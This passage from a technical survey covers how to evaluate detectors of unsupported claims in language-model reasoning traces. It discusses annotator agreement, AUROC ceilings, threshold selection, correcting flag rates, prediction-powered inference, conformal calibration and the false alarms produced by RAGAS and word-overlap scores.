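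Annotators agreed more in English on the yes-or-no question about unsupported claims, with kappas between 0.146 and 0.583 for the three pairs. In the best pair, one person flagged 52.5% of traces and the other 48.1%. Combined with their kappa, these rates imply that they agreed on about 79% of traces.

In Korean, kappa was close to zero for most pairs of annotators, partly because some annotators flagged almost everything or almost nothing. H flagged every trace, which makes kappa zero with any other annotator because observed and chance agreement are then equal. L flagged only 5%. In English, H's rate fell to 72% and L's rose to 52.5%. A difference in the material would probably have moved both rates in the same direction, so H and L seem to have lacked a fixed idea of what counts as unsupported. However, language, subject and task length all changed together, so the study can't show why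 the rates changed.

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, also found low agreement, but on a different question. Two annotators labelled the style of reasoning traces as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed. Kappa was 0.29 on 34 traces from a reasoning model and 0.15 on 34 traces from a related model without special training in reasoning.

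The annotators had also noted whether each trace contained explicit logical language, everyday interpretation or uncertainty. When Ozeki and colleagues built new labels from these simpler notes, kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other. They conclude that the annotators saw the same signals in the reasoning model's traces but combined them differently, whereas the other model's traces were themselves ambiguous. With 34 traces per model, kappa can easily be off by 0.25, so the contrast between the models is tentative.

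Other studies report much better agreement. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators judged whether a quotation fully supported, partly supported or did not support a clinical claim, with a kappa of 0.85 over 70 pairs. In *MM-CoT* (2025), three experts checked 1,500 specially constructed items about images and videos and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 on whether an event was visible. The table lists these results with those for harder tasks. The kappas are not strictly comparable, because the labels and their prevalence differ.

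| Study | What people judged | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| *MM-CoT* | Whether an event is visible | 0.86 |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Whether one quotation supports one claim | 0.85 |
| Kang and colleagues | Which of three chains is best grounded in an image | 0.55 |
| Shin, English | Whether a trace contains an unsupported claim | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| *SimInter* | Whether a claim has at least partial support | 0.11 to 0.37 |
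| Ozeki and colleagues | Whether a trace's style is formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed | 0.15 and 0.29 |

### Training, task or construct

Lack of training is one possible explanation for the low figures. Shin's raters had no specialised training, while Kang and colleagues admitted only people who reached a kappa of 0.70 against reference rankings on five practice items. Five items are too few for a dependable test. With yes-or-no labels, for example, a single disagreement would usually lower kappa to about 0.6. The two studies also differ in so many other ways that the gap between them can't be attributed to training. Expert annotators in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* also had a kappa of only 0.067, although errors were so rare there that a few disagreements could have caused it.

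The task probably matters more. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the annotator had one claim and the exact quotation meant to support it. Shin's raters had to split a trace into claims, search the evidence for each one and then combine their judgements. Combining judgements magnifies small differences in strictness, just as it magnifies a proxy's false alarms when a single flag is enough to fail a whole trace. Adlakha and colleagues' annotators judged whole answers against a single passage and reached 0.71, which suggests that the amount of searching and combining matters.

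The choice of construct and labels has the clearest effect on agreement, because two studies varied the scoring while keeping the same annotators and traces. Ozeki and colleagues did this with their simpler labels. For *MR-Align* (2025), two people labeled each of 775 reasoning steps with one or two of 15 reasoning strategies. Kappa was 0.508 when their labels had to match exactly and 0.832 when one person's labels only had to include the other's. Some of that rise is automatic because the second rule is more lenient, but it also shows that many disagreements were about whether to add a second label.

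Annotators can label reasoning traces consistently. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, two annotators sorted 500 items into four classes with a kappa of 0.93. When agreement is low, the first things to check are the criterion, the labels and the unit of annotation. None of these studies varied annotator training alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

### The ceiling on a proxy's score

Errors in the labels limit how well any proxy can appear to perform. Suppose half of all claims are unsupported and each annotator independently mislabels a share *e* of them at random, with *e* below one half. The kappa between two annotators is then (1 − 2*e*)². A perfect proxy would agree with one annotator on a share 1 − *e* of claims, and its measured AUROC would be the same number:

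highest AUROC = 1 − *e* = (1 + √κ) / 2.

A majority vote of three such annotators contains fewer errors and raises the ceiling.

| Kappa between two annotators | Highest AUROC, one annotator's labels | Highest AUROC, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

By this calculation, an AUROC of 0.75 could be close to the best possible result with one set of labels and mediocre with another. But the ceiling holds only if the annotators' errors are random, and high agreement doesn't show that they are, because annotators can share an error. If they all skim and pass step 3 of the clinic trace because every word in it appears in the note, a word-overlap score will match their labels better than a perfect checker would.

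Shin had planned to test an automatic score, which combines embedding similarity with an entailment model, against the human ratings, and had predicted a correlation above 0.70. After seeing how little the raters agreed, Shin didn't calculate the correlation. That was reasonable, since the ratings could hardly have confirmed or refuted the score. Shin also argues that the score is a better reference point than such ratings because it ranks the tested methods in the same order when a different model splits the text into claims. But a score can be consistent and still be wrong, as overlap precision is about step 3.

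The highest AUROC a proxy can reach against noisy labels is lower when unsupported claims are rare. If 6% of claims are unsupported, an annotator who mislabels a random 5% of claims will correctly flag 57 unsupported claims in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 47 supported ones. Only 55% of those flags are right, and a perfect proxy would have a measured AUROC of 0.77. If money for extra labels is limited, blindly rechecking the claims that either annotator called unsupported will remove the most errors. Those claims should be mixed with claims that both annotators called supported, so that the person checking them can't guess why they were chosen.

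## Setting a threshold and estimating the true rate

Flagging claims with a proxy requires a threshold, the score from which a claim is flagged. Suppose the score is 1 minus overlap precision, so that a higher score means a more suspect claim. AUROC and Spearman's correlation depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave both unchanged, but a rule that flags scores above 0.5 would no longer flag anything. Precision, recall and Cohen's kappa measure the decisions at one threshold, and they can be poor even when the ranking is good.

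In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to find the token at which a hallucination starts. Only 2.4% of the tokens in one test set started a hallucination. The simplest classifier had an AUROC of 0.90, but at its threshold it found only 39% of those tokens, and 68% of its flags were wrong.

A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance that the claim is unsupported, either. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, 74% of an entailment model's scores lay between 0.9 and 1, regardless of the true label. The detector whose scores best matched the real error rates ranked only fourth of six by AUROC. A default threshold such as 0.5 therefore has no special meaning, and choosing a better threshold requires labels.

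### Choosing the threshold on separate labels

Trying every threshold on the labelled claims and keeping the best one overstates how well that threshold performs, because it came out best partly by chance in that sample.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect in medicine. They had questionnaire scores for 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression. They drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and chose the best cut-off in each sample by Youden's index:

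*J* = recall + specificity − 1.

Compared with the full data, the samples overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 people, 4.9 with 200, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Specificity, the share of negative cases that a test correctly passes (for a proxy, the share of supported claims it doesn't flag), stayed within one point. A sample of 100 people contained only about ten with depression, and 100 claims with a similar share of unsupported ones would be just as weak a basis for estimating recall.

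The threshold should be chosen on one part of the labels, and recall and specificity measured on the other. For example, *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) sets each detector's threshold on 100 separate samples and keeps it fixed for the main evaluation. All claims from one trace should go into the same part, because errors can recur within a trace. Anyone who uses labels to pick an encoder or a chunk size should also use only the first part.

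Youden's index gives recall and specificity equal weight, which may not suit the task. Suppose threshold A has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85, while a stricter threshold B has a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.97. A has the higher index, 0.65 against 0.47. If 108 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, A misses about 22 and raises 134 false alarms, while B misses 54 and raises 27. B is the better choice unless a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm.

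### How prevalence changes precision

Write *r* for recall, *s* for specificity and π for prevalence. Then:

precision = *r*π / [*r*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)].

The numerator is the share of all claims that the proxy flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share that it flags falsely. If 500 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, threshold A catches 400 of them and raises 75 false alarms, so its precision is 400/475 = 0.84. If only 108 are unsupported, it catches 86 and raises 134 false alarms, so its precision falls to 86/220 = 0.39.

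| Prevalence | Claims flagged | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 10.8% | 22.0% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 16.3% | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Every row has the same recall and specificity, and therefore the same balanced accuracy (the mean of the two), 0.825. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer, warns that a test can have good balanced accuracy and still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. The same can happen with a proxy tested on a benchmark where half the claims are bad.

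### Correcting the measured flag rate

Sometimes the aim is to learn how often a model makes unsupported claims, without needing to know which ones they are. The flag rate *f* is a poor estimate by itself because it leaves out the misses and counts the false alarms:

*f* = *r*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the corrected rate:

π = (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1).

If threshold A flags 22% of claims, the estimated true rate is (0.22 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65, or about 10.8%. Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests.

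Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that whether the raw flag rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate. For threshold A, the raw flag rate is correct only when the true rate is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) = 43%, because false alarms and misses are then equally numerous. The raw flag rate is too high when the true rate is below 43% and too low when it is above.

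Because false alarms and misses offset each other, a method can estimate the rate well and still be wrong about many individual items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) uses 201 human labels to compare several ways of deciding whether a title suggested by a language model exists in a catalogue. A popular word-matching rule had an F1 of 0.86 for identifying real titles but overestimated their share by 14 percentage points. An LLM judge had a similar F1, 0.90, but underestimated the share by only 4 points. It made 24 errors, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, so most of them cancelled. The labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have raised its score.

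F1 was a poor measure of how accurately a rule estimated the rate. Accepting every title as real gave an F1 of 0.78, higher than two of the four string-matching rules achieved, but overstated the share of real titles by 36 percentage points.

The correction also requires recall, specificity and the flag rate to be measured over the same unit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) calculates that if a checker with recall near 0.2 and no false alarms flags 10% of an agent's turns, the true rate is about 50%. The paper presents this as a rough illustration because its recall was measured over patterns of defects, not turns. For the same reason, a proxy's recall over whole traces is unsuitable for correcting a flag rate over claims.

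### The uncertainty that the audit adds

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. If the proxy scores *N* claims, and annotators have labelled *m*₁ unsupported and *m*₀ supported ones, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

(1/*J*) × √[*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − π)²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + π²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁].

Suppose *N* is 10,000 and there are 100 labels of each kind. For threshold A, the 95% interval is 10.8% plus or minus 9.8 percentage points, or roughly 1% to 21%. Treating recall and specificity as exactly known would give a margin of only 1.2 points. Scoring more claims would barely narrow the interval, because about 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate.

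Most of the claims are supported, so a small error in specificity greatly changes the expected number of false alarms. Moving labels to supported claims therefore helps. Dividing the same 200 labels into 176 supported and 24 unsupported claims gives an interval of plus or minus 7.8 points. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the observed error rates to divide the rest. In their simulations, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals built around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates.

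The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same trace often aren't. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on randomly redrawn data. Each of the 10,000 repetitions redraws whole papers along with their reviews, draws new values of recall and specificity to account for uncertainty from the limited audit, and applies the correction. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. For reasoning traces, the natural unit to redraw is the whole trace.

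Dividing by *J* makes the correction unstable when a proxy performs little better than guessing. With a recall of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, *J* is 0.05, and a flag rate of 52% gives a corrected rate of 0.02 / 0.05 = 40%. If specificity were really 0.48, a difference few audits can detect, the corrected rate would be zero.

The estimate can be negative. If threshold A flagged only 10% of claims, the formula would give −7.7%, because a specificity of 0.85 implies more false alarms than there are flags. Either the proxy behaves differently on the new claims or the audit misjudged its specificity. Ravikumar's correction gave impossible rates for three of four models on a film catalogue, where only three of the labelled titles were missing from it.

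### Comparing two models

A proxy with the same error rates on two models may still rank them correctly, but those rates often depend on how a model writes. Suppose model X makes unsupported claims 12% of the time and model Y 10%. The proxy's recall is 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.85 for X and 0.75 for Y, because Y paraphrases more. The proxy flags 22.8% of X's claims and 30.5% of Y's, which makes Y look worse. Correcting both figures with X's error rates gives 12% and 23.8%, which widens the false gap from 7.7 points to 11.8.

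Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same recall and specificity for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that clearly excluded zero. The judge's Youden index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

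Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's index, and the difference between the indices with its interval, before trusting any shared correction. The judge was so poor on Gemma's answers that no correction could have fixed the comparison cheaply.

The same problem affects comparisons between prompts. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists and used an automatic scorer to find unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.92, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 1 in 38 under one prompt to 7 in 21 under another. Telling the models that they surely knew the answer seemed to raise the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral prompt. With labels from a separate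 language model, the increase was only 2.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The small counts leave the false-alarm rates uncertain, and another model's labels aren't ground truth, but the example shows that a high pooled F1 doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the difference between prompts.

### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label claims anyway, they could label a random sample and count the unsupported ones. With 200 random claims at a prevalence of 10.8%, the 95% interval is plus or minus 4.3 points, much narrower than the interval from the corrected flag rate. Lee and colleagues showed that, when recall and specificity are equal, the correction does better only if both exceed about 0.85, even at a prevalence of 50%. By the same formula, both must exceed about 0.93 at 10.8%. None of the seven LLM judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection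 of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the human count with the proxy's scores on a much larger set. It corrects the proxy's flag rate on the unlabelled claims by subtracting the proxy's average error in the random labelled sample. Suppose the proxy flags 22% of 10,000 unlabelled claims. In a labelled sample of 200, it flags 46 (23%), but annotators find only 24 unsupported (12%). The proxy overcounts by 11 percentage points in the sample, so the estimate is 22% − 11% = 11%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested the method on several scientific datasets. Treating predictions as true labels gave intervals that missed the true value in every application.

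With a weak proxy, the adjustment can add more noise than the large sample removes. A tuned version, PPI++, therefore uses a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled claims − flag rate in the sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value for threshold A is about 0.36, so the estimate becomes 12% + 0.36 × (22% − 23%) = 11.6%. This is lower than the 12% found by human annotation because the proxy flagged slightly more claims in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that unsupported claims were slightly overrepresented in the sample.

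*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method. Its formulas produce the following intervals for threshold A with 200 random labels.

| Method | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Corrected flag rate | ±7.8 |
| PPI | ±5.3 |
| Human labels alone | ±4.3 |
| PPI++ | ±3.8 |

Ordinary PPI does worse than ignoring the proxy, and the tuned version does only a little better. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) explains the size of the gain. With plenty of unlabelled data, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the automatic and human scores. Threshold A's correlation of 0.49 saves about 24% of the labels, and saving half would take a correlation of 0.71. A graded score may correlate better with the labels than a yes-or-no flag,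 so both are worth trying.

Gao and colleagues tested PPI++ on machine translation. Intervals based on one automatic metric alone contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%, while intervals that combined the metric with human ratings stayed close to 95%. A learned metric saved more human work than BLEU, which counts matching word sequences. Lexical proxies for support could have the same disadvantage, but Gao and colleagues didn't test any.

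*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when the sample is very small, because λ has to be estimated too. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labelled items. This minimum is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20.

PPI also requires the labelled claims to have a similar prevalence to the unlabelled ones, whereas the corrected flag rate doesn't. Suppose the labels come from an old benchmark where half the claims are unsupported. Threshold A flags 47.5% there, an undercount of 2.5 points, so PPI adds 2.5 points to a new flag rate of 22% and gives 24.5%. The corrected flag rate still gives 10.8%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it, but this assumes that recall and specificity haven't changed. A new batch of traces with more derived claims could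 easily lower the proxy's specificity. When a fresh random sample can be labelled, PPI++ is the better choice, and the weights already described for labelled bands can correct for unequal sampling.

### Conformal calibration

An operator may care less about the overall rate than about limiting misses, for example to at most 10% of unsupported claims. Conformal calibration chooses a threshold with such a limit, using only claims that annotators have labelled unsupported:

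1. Choose the tolerated miss rate α.
2. Collect *n* known unsupported claims that played no part in designing the proxy.
3. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest suspicion.
4. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1) × α, rounded down.
5. Use the *k*-th smallest score as the threshold, and flag every new claim that scores at least as high.

With 99 unsupported claims and α = 0.10, *k* is 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. If *k* rounds down to 0, there are too few unsupported claims to set a threshold, and the only way to meet the limit is to flag every claim. A 10% limit requires at least 9 unsupported claims, and a 5% limit requires at least 19.

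The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the *n* old claims and one new unsupported claim is equally likely. Suppose first that no two scores are equal. The new score then has the same chance, 1/(*n* + 1), of taking any place among all *n* + 1 scores. The proxy misses the new claim only if it scores below the threshold, which means that at most *k* − 1 old scores lie below it. In other words, it must take one of the lowest *k* places. The chance of that is

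*k*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

In the example, this is 10/100. Tied scores can only reduce the number of misses, because a claim that scores exactly at the threshold gets flagged. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives the same proof for the highest ranks instead of the lowest.

Rounding *k* down matters because rounding up can push the bound above α. *The Semantic Illusion* rounds up. With 595 claims and α = 0.05, this gives *k* = 30 and a bound of 30/596, or 5.03%. That excess is trivial, but with 25 claims and α = 0.10, rounding up allows a miss rate of 3/26, or 11.5%, while rounding down allows 7.7%.

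The limit applies to the miss rate averaged over possible calibration samples and new claims, so the threshold from any one sample can have a higher miss rate. With 99 calibration claims and *k* = 10, the true miss rate varies across samples with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, assuming independent scores without ties. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

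None of the steps uses a supported claim, so the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. Even random scores would satisfy it, but a threshold that let through 10% of unsupported claims would then flag 90% of supported ones. In *The Semantic Illusion*, an embedding-based threshold came within half a percentage point of its 95% recall target on one benchmark but flagged every supported answer.

Word overlap can fail in the same way. Step 3 of the clinic trace has an overlap precision of 1 and therefore a suspicion score of 0, the lowest possible. If ten of the 99 calibration claims are contradictions like this one, the tenth-lowest score is also 0, and the rule flags everything. Breaking ties at random, as in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), would leave some claims unflagged and keep the miss rate at its limit, but it could flag one of two identical claims and not the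 other.

Labelling mistakes can have a similar effect, because a few supported claims that annotators wrongly called unsupported may have very low suspicion scores and pull the threshold down. Any recheck of the lowest-scoring calibration claims should be as blind as the original labelling.

Calibrating the threshold on supported claims can instead limit false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) does this with examples free of hallucinations. This method does not bound the miss rate. If the proxy separates supported from unsupported claims badly, no single threshold can keep both rates low.

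Exchangeability can also fail after calibration, when the model, its settings or the kind of source changes. Suppose a threshold misses 2% of inventions and 34% of contradictions. If a quarter of unsupported claims are contradictions, the overall miss rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 34% = 10%. If a newer model produces fewer inventions, so that contradictions make up half of its unsupported claims, the same threshold misses 18%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) develops methods for handling changes in the mix of groups, including a version for hallucination detection. It is simpler to label a new set of unsupported claims and reset the threshold whenever the model changes.

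## Supported reasoning that is wrongly flagged

Moving a threshold trades false alarms against misses, but no threshold can separate a correct claim from an invented one with the same score. The table lists seven harmless statements that someone might write about the clinic note. Each score is overlap precision, the share of the statement's content words that occur in the note.

| Cause of the low score | Statement | Overlap precision |
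|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The practice saw 120 people in March. | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | Patients increased by 25% from March to April. | 0.60 |
| Unit conversion | The clinic treated ten dozen patients in March. | 0.67 |
| Valid inference | April was the busier month. | 0.33 |
| Common knowledge | April has 30 days. | 0.33 |
| Advice | The clinic should hire a nurse. | 0.33 |
| Missing information | The note gives no reason for the rise. | 0 |

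A rule that flags scores below 0.7 flags all seven but misses the contradicted step 3, which scores 1. The last statement gets the same score as the invented flu outbreak. Flagging "April has 30 days" is a false alarm only if the criterion allows common knowledge. Advice makes no claim about the source unless it includes a fact, so ideally it would not be scored.

Summaries have less of this problem because they are meant to restate the source. A reasoning step that only restates the source makes no progress toward an answer. Someone who asks how fast the clinic is growing needs the 25%, which isn't in the note. The proxies are therefore more likely to wrongly flag steps that infer something than steps that report, and the inferences are often the most useful part of the trace.

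### How the causes show in labelled data

False alarms from paraphrase tend to come from whichever model rewords its source most. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) compared pattern-based detectors with labels on which two annotators agreed. One detector flagged statements about trends, such as "margins remained stable", if the key word was absent from the source. Eight of its nine false alarms were faithful paraphrases by an ordinary Mistral 7B model.

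These errors reversed a comparison between two models. The trend detector flagged 17.9% of the ordinary model's summaries and 3.8% of those from a version fine-tuned on financial text. But a more reliable detector of invented sums of money flagged 15 of the ordinary model's 240 summaries and 198 of the fine-tuned model's.

When the unmatched word is a number, the cause is usually format, units or arithmetic. Six of the seven false alarms from the money detector were figures that the ordinary model had copied correctly but written in another form, such as "$X million". *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* describes the same problem when comparing answers with reference answers, using the example of "four seasons" and "4 seasons". Arithmetic is a different case because no single number in the source equals the flagged one.

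Valid inferences are harder to recognise, because they can resemble claims whose evidence is missing from the checker's input. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) examined over 300 mistakes GPT-3.5 made when judging whether evidence supported a claim. In more than 66% of them, the model overlooked details or failed to summarise or infer as people naturally do. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had seen a whole web page, while the model had seen only an extract. These figures include unsupported claims that the model accepted as well as supported claims that it flagged.

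Annotators disagree more about additions that rest on common knowledge. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) labelled 660 summaries by ten models and used "benign" for additions that the passage doesn't support but that a reader would accept from world knowledge, common sense or logic. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for the clear labels, "consistent" and "unwanted", but fell to 0.679 when benign additions counted as consistent. The treatment of benign additions also affected the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth for avoiding unwanted content, but joint seventh when questionable and benign additions also counted against it. Bao and colleagues had selected summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so such cases are probably rarer in ordinary use.

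### How RAGAS produces the same false alarms

RAGAS is a widely used set of scores for systems that answer from retrieved documents. Its faithfulness score doesn't match words. As Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, describe it, a language model splits an answer into short statements and then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the context supports each one. The score is

F = |V| / |S|,

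where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the model judges supported.

Suppose an answer about the clinic has four statements: step 1, the correct figure of 25%, "The note gives no reason for the rise" and "The manager should ask the staff". If the model marks only step 1 as supported, the answer scores 1/4. A second answer gives both monthly figures, mentions the two nurses and blames a flu outbreak. All of this except the outbreak is in the note, so the second answer scores 3/4. Any threshold that flags the second answer also flags the first, which has no errors.

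Es and colleagues validated the RAGAS faithfulness score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. Annotators chose the more faithful of two answers, one written with the page's text and one without it, and RAGAS gave that answer the higher score 95% of the time. This shows that the score can rank an easy pair, but not that a faithful answer scores close to 1.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested RAGAS on a harder kind of answer. His pilot used 30 three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools, and the reference material often covered only some of the parts. For example, a student might ask about degree requirements, English scores and grades when the material covers only the first two. A good response answers those and admits it can't answer the third. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question five times.

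Without an instruction to stay within the material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama did so on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction cut these rates to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. The models then mostly withheld an answer where they should, which can lower a faithfulness score.

Mohammadi used RAGAS to score 20 responses from earlier runs, which he had labelled by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. He had found at least one unsupported claim in 15 of them and judged the other five clean. All 20 scored below 1, including the five clean ones, and no threshold separated the two groups. Flagging any score below 1 therefore meant flagging every response, which matched his labels in 15 of 20 cases.

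Mohammadi's own LLM judge agreed with him on 19 of the 20. His judge and RAGAS both used Claude Haiku 4.5, so a weak model can't explain the gap, but their instructions differed. His judge checked for unsupported claims about each part of the question and accepted an admission that the material didn't cover a part. RAGAS counted such admissions as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic on the supplied figures.

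When advice and admissions are wrongly flagged, the criterion is at fault, because no statement in the context could support them. Rejecting a correctly calculated 25% is instead a mistake in applying the criterion. Es and colleagues define a faithful answer as one whose claims can be inferred from the context, so the figure should pass.

The sample is too small to measure how often RAGAS rejects clean responses. If RAGAS gave a perfect score to 45% of them, a random sample of five would still include no perfect scores about 5% of the time. No threshold separated the clean responses from the unclean ones, but the AUROC, which Mohammadi doesn't report, could still be high. Five clean and 15 unclean responses make 75 pairs, and one pair in the wrong order is enough to rule out perfect separation.

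He also wrote the rubric and did all the labelling. When he reviewed his second labelling round, he found five mistakes among 30 parts, including a missed claim. Only five responses were clean, so one or two wrong labels would noticeably change the measured false-alarm rate. The pilot is good evidence that these false alarms occur, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often.

### Changing the judge in the pilot

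A more suitable criterion still leaves room for disagreement over what counts as a paraphrase. Mohammadi's rules allow a rewording that keeps the meaning but not one that strengthens it, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". In his last round of labelling, he and the Haiku judge agreed on 20 of 30 parts (Cohen's kappa 0.52). When he reread the ten disagreements, he decided that the judge had missed three strengthened answers and that he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases.

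He then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score all the responses again. The table shows the results for responses written without the instruction to stay within the material.

| Measure | Model that answered | Haiku as judge | Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | Haiku | 25% | 56% |
| | Llama | 26% | 41% |
| All parts handled correctly | Haiku | 54% | 30% |
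| | Llama | 44% | 32% |

When Haiku was the judge, Haiku's share of parts handled correctly was 10 percentage points higher than Llama's, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19 points higher. When Sonnet was the judge, Haiku's share was 2 points lower, with an interval from 11 points lower to 8 points higher. Haiku may have graded its own answers leniently, but it also graded Llama's leniently, and the two models write differently, so the cause of the difference between the judges' results is unclear.

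The data don't show that Sonnet was right, either. It matched Mohammadi's labels on 22 of the 30 parts (kappa 0.61), only two more than Haiku. Those parts also came from responses written with the extra instruction, but the ranking changed on responses written without it.

### When a false alarm causes an error

False alarms do more damage when a program acts on them. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) studies a system in which one model answers questions, another checks each claim against retrieved guideline passages, and the first rewrites whatever the checker rejects. The paper's manual audit of all 606 initial rejections found that 284 were real hallucinations and 235 agreed with the guidelines. Another 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline.

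The checker could label a claim "unverifiable" instead of rejecting it, so missing information in the source doesn't explain the 235 errors. Masimov and colleagues point to the difficulty of matching units, wording and patient groups, but don't count the errors by cause. After they grouped repeated claims, there were 75 correct claims that the checker had rejected, and the system rewrote 15 of these into false ones.

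### Repairs and what they let through

Each repair below lets one of the seven harmless statements pass. The last column gives an unsupported statement that the same repair lets through, and arrows show the change in overlap precision. The cut-off is still 0.7.

| Repair | Correct statement | Unsupported statement that also passes |
|---|---|---|
| Convert formats and units | "The clinic treated ten dozen patients in March" (0.67 → 1) | "Ten dozen nurses left" (0.5 → 1) |
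| Recompute numbers from the source | "Patients increased by 25% from March to April" (0.6 → 0.8) | "Patients increased by 20% from March to April" (0.6 → 0.8) |
| Match lemmas (dictionary forms) and synonyms | "The practice saw 120 people in March" (0.4 → 1) | "Two nurses remained" (0.67 → 1) |
| Add permitted background facts | "April has 30 days" (0.33 → 1) | "30 nurses left" (0.67 → 1) |
| Exempt inferences | "April was the busier month" (0.33 → not scored) | "A flu outbreak caused the rise" (0 → not scored) |
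| Exempt advice | "The clinic should hire a nurse" (0.33 → not scored) | "The clinic should contain the flu outbreak" (0.25 → not scored) |
| Exempt statements that information is missing | "The note gives no reason for the rise" (0 → not scored) | "The note gives no figure for April" (0.25 → not scored) |

*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) searches the original paper for each extracted value and accepts rounded figures, fractions and scaled units, so 0.548 volts matches 548 millivolts. Accepting rounded figures can also let errors through, because a mistaken efficiency of 21.4% would match "21%" in the paper just as a correct 21.3% does.

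Recomputation is riskier if the program may combine any numbers. The wrong 20% in the table passes because 30 is 20% of 150, although the rise should be measured from March's 120. Each pair of numbers gives up to seven results from sums, differences, products, ratios and percentage changes. A report with 20 numbers therefore yields up to 1,330 figures that a false claim might match by accident.

Specifying which numbers the claim refers to is safer. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes storing each value in a record with its unit, its date and the thing it describes. Any number that doesn't match a record stays marked as unverified. For example, a record of 150 patients for April would leave the 120 in step 3 unverified. However, someone first has to turn the source into records.

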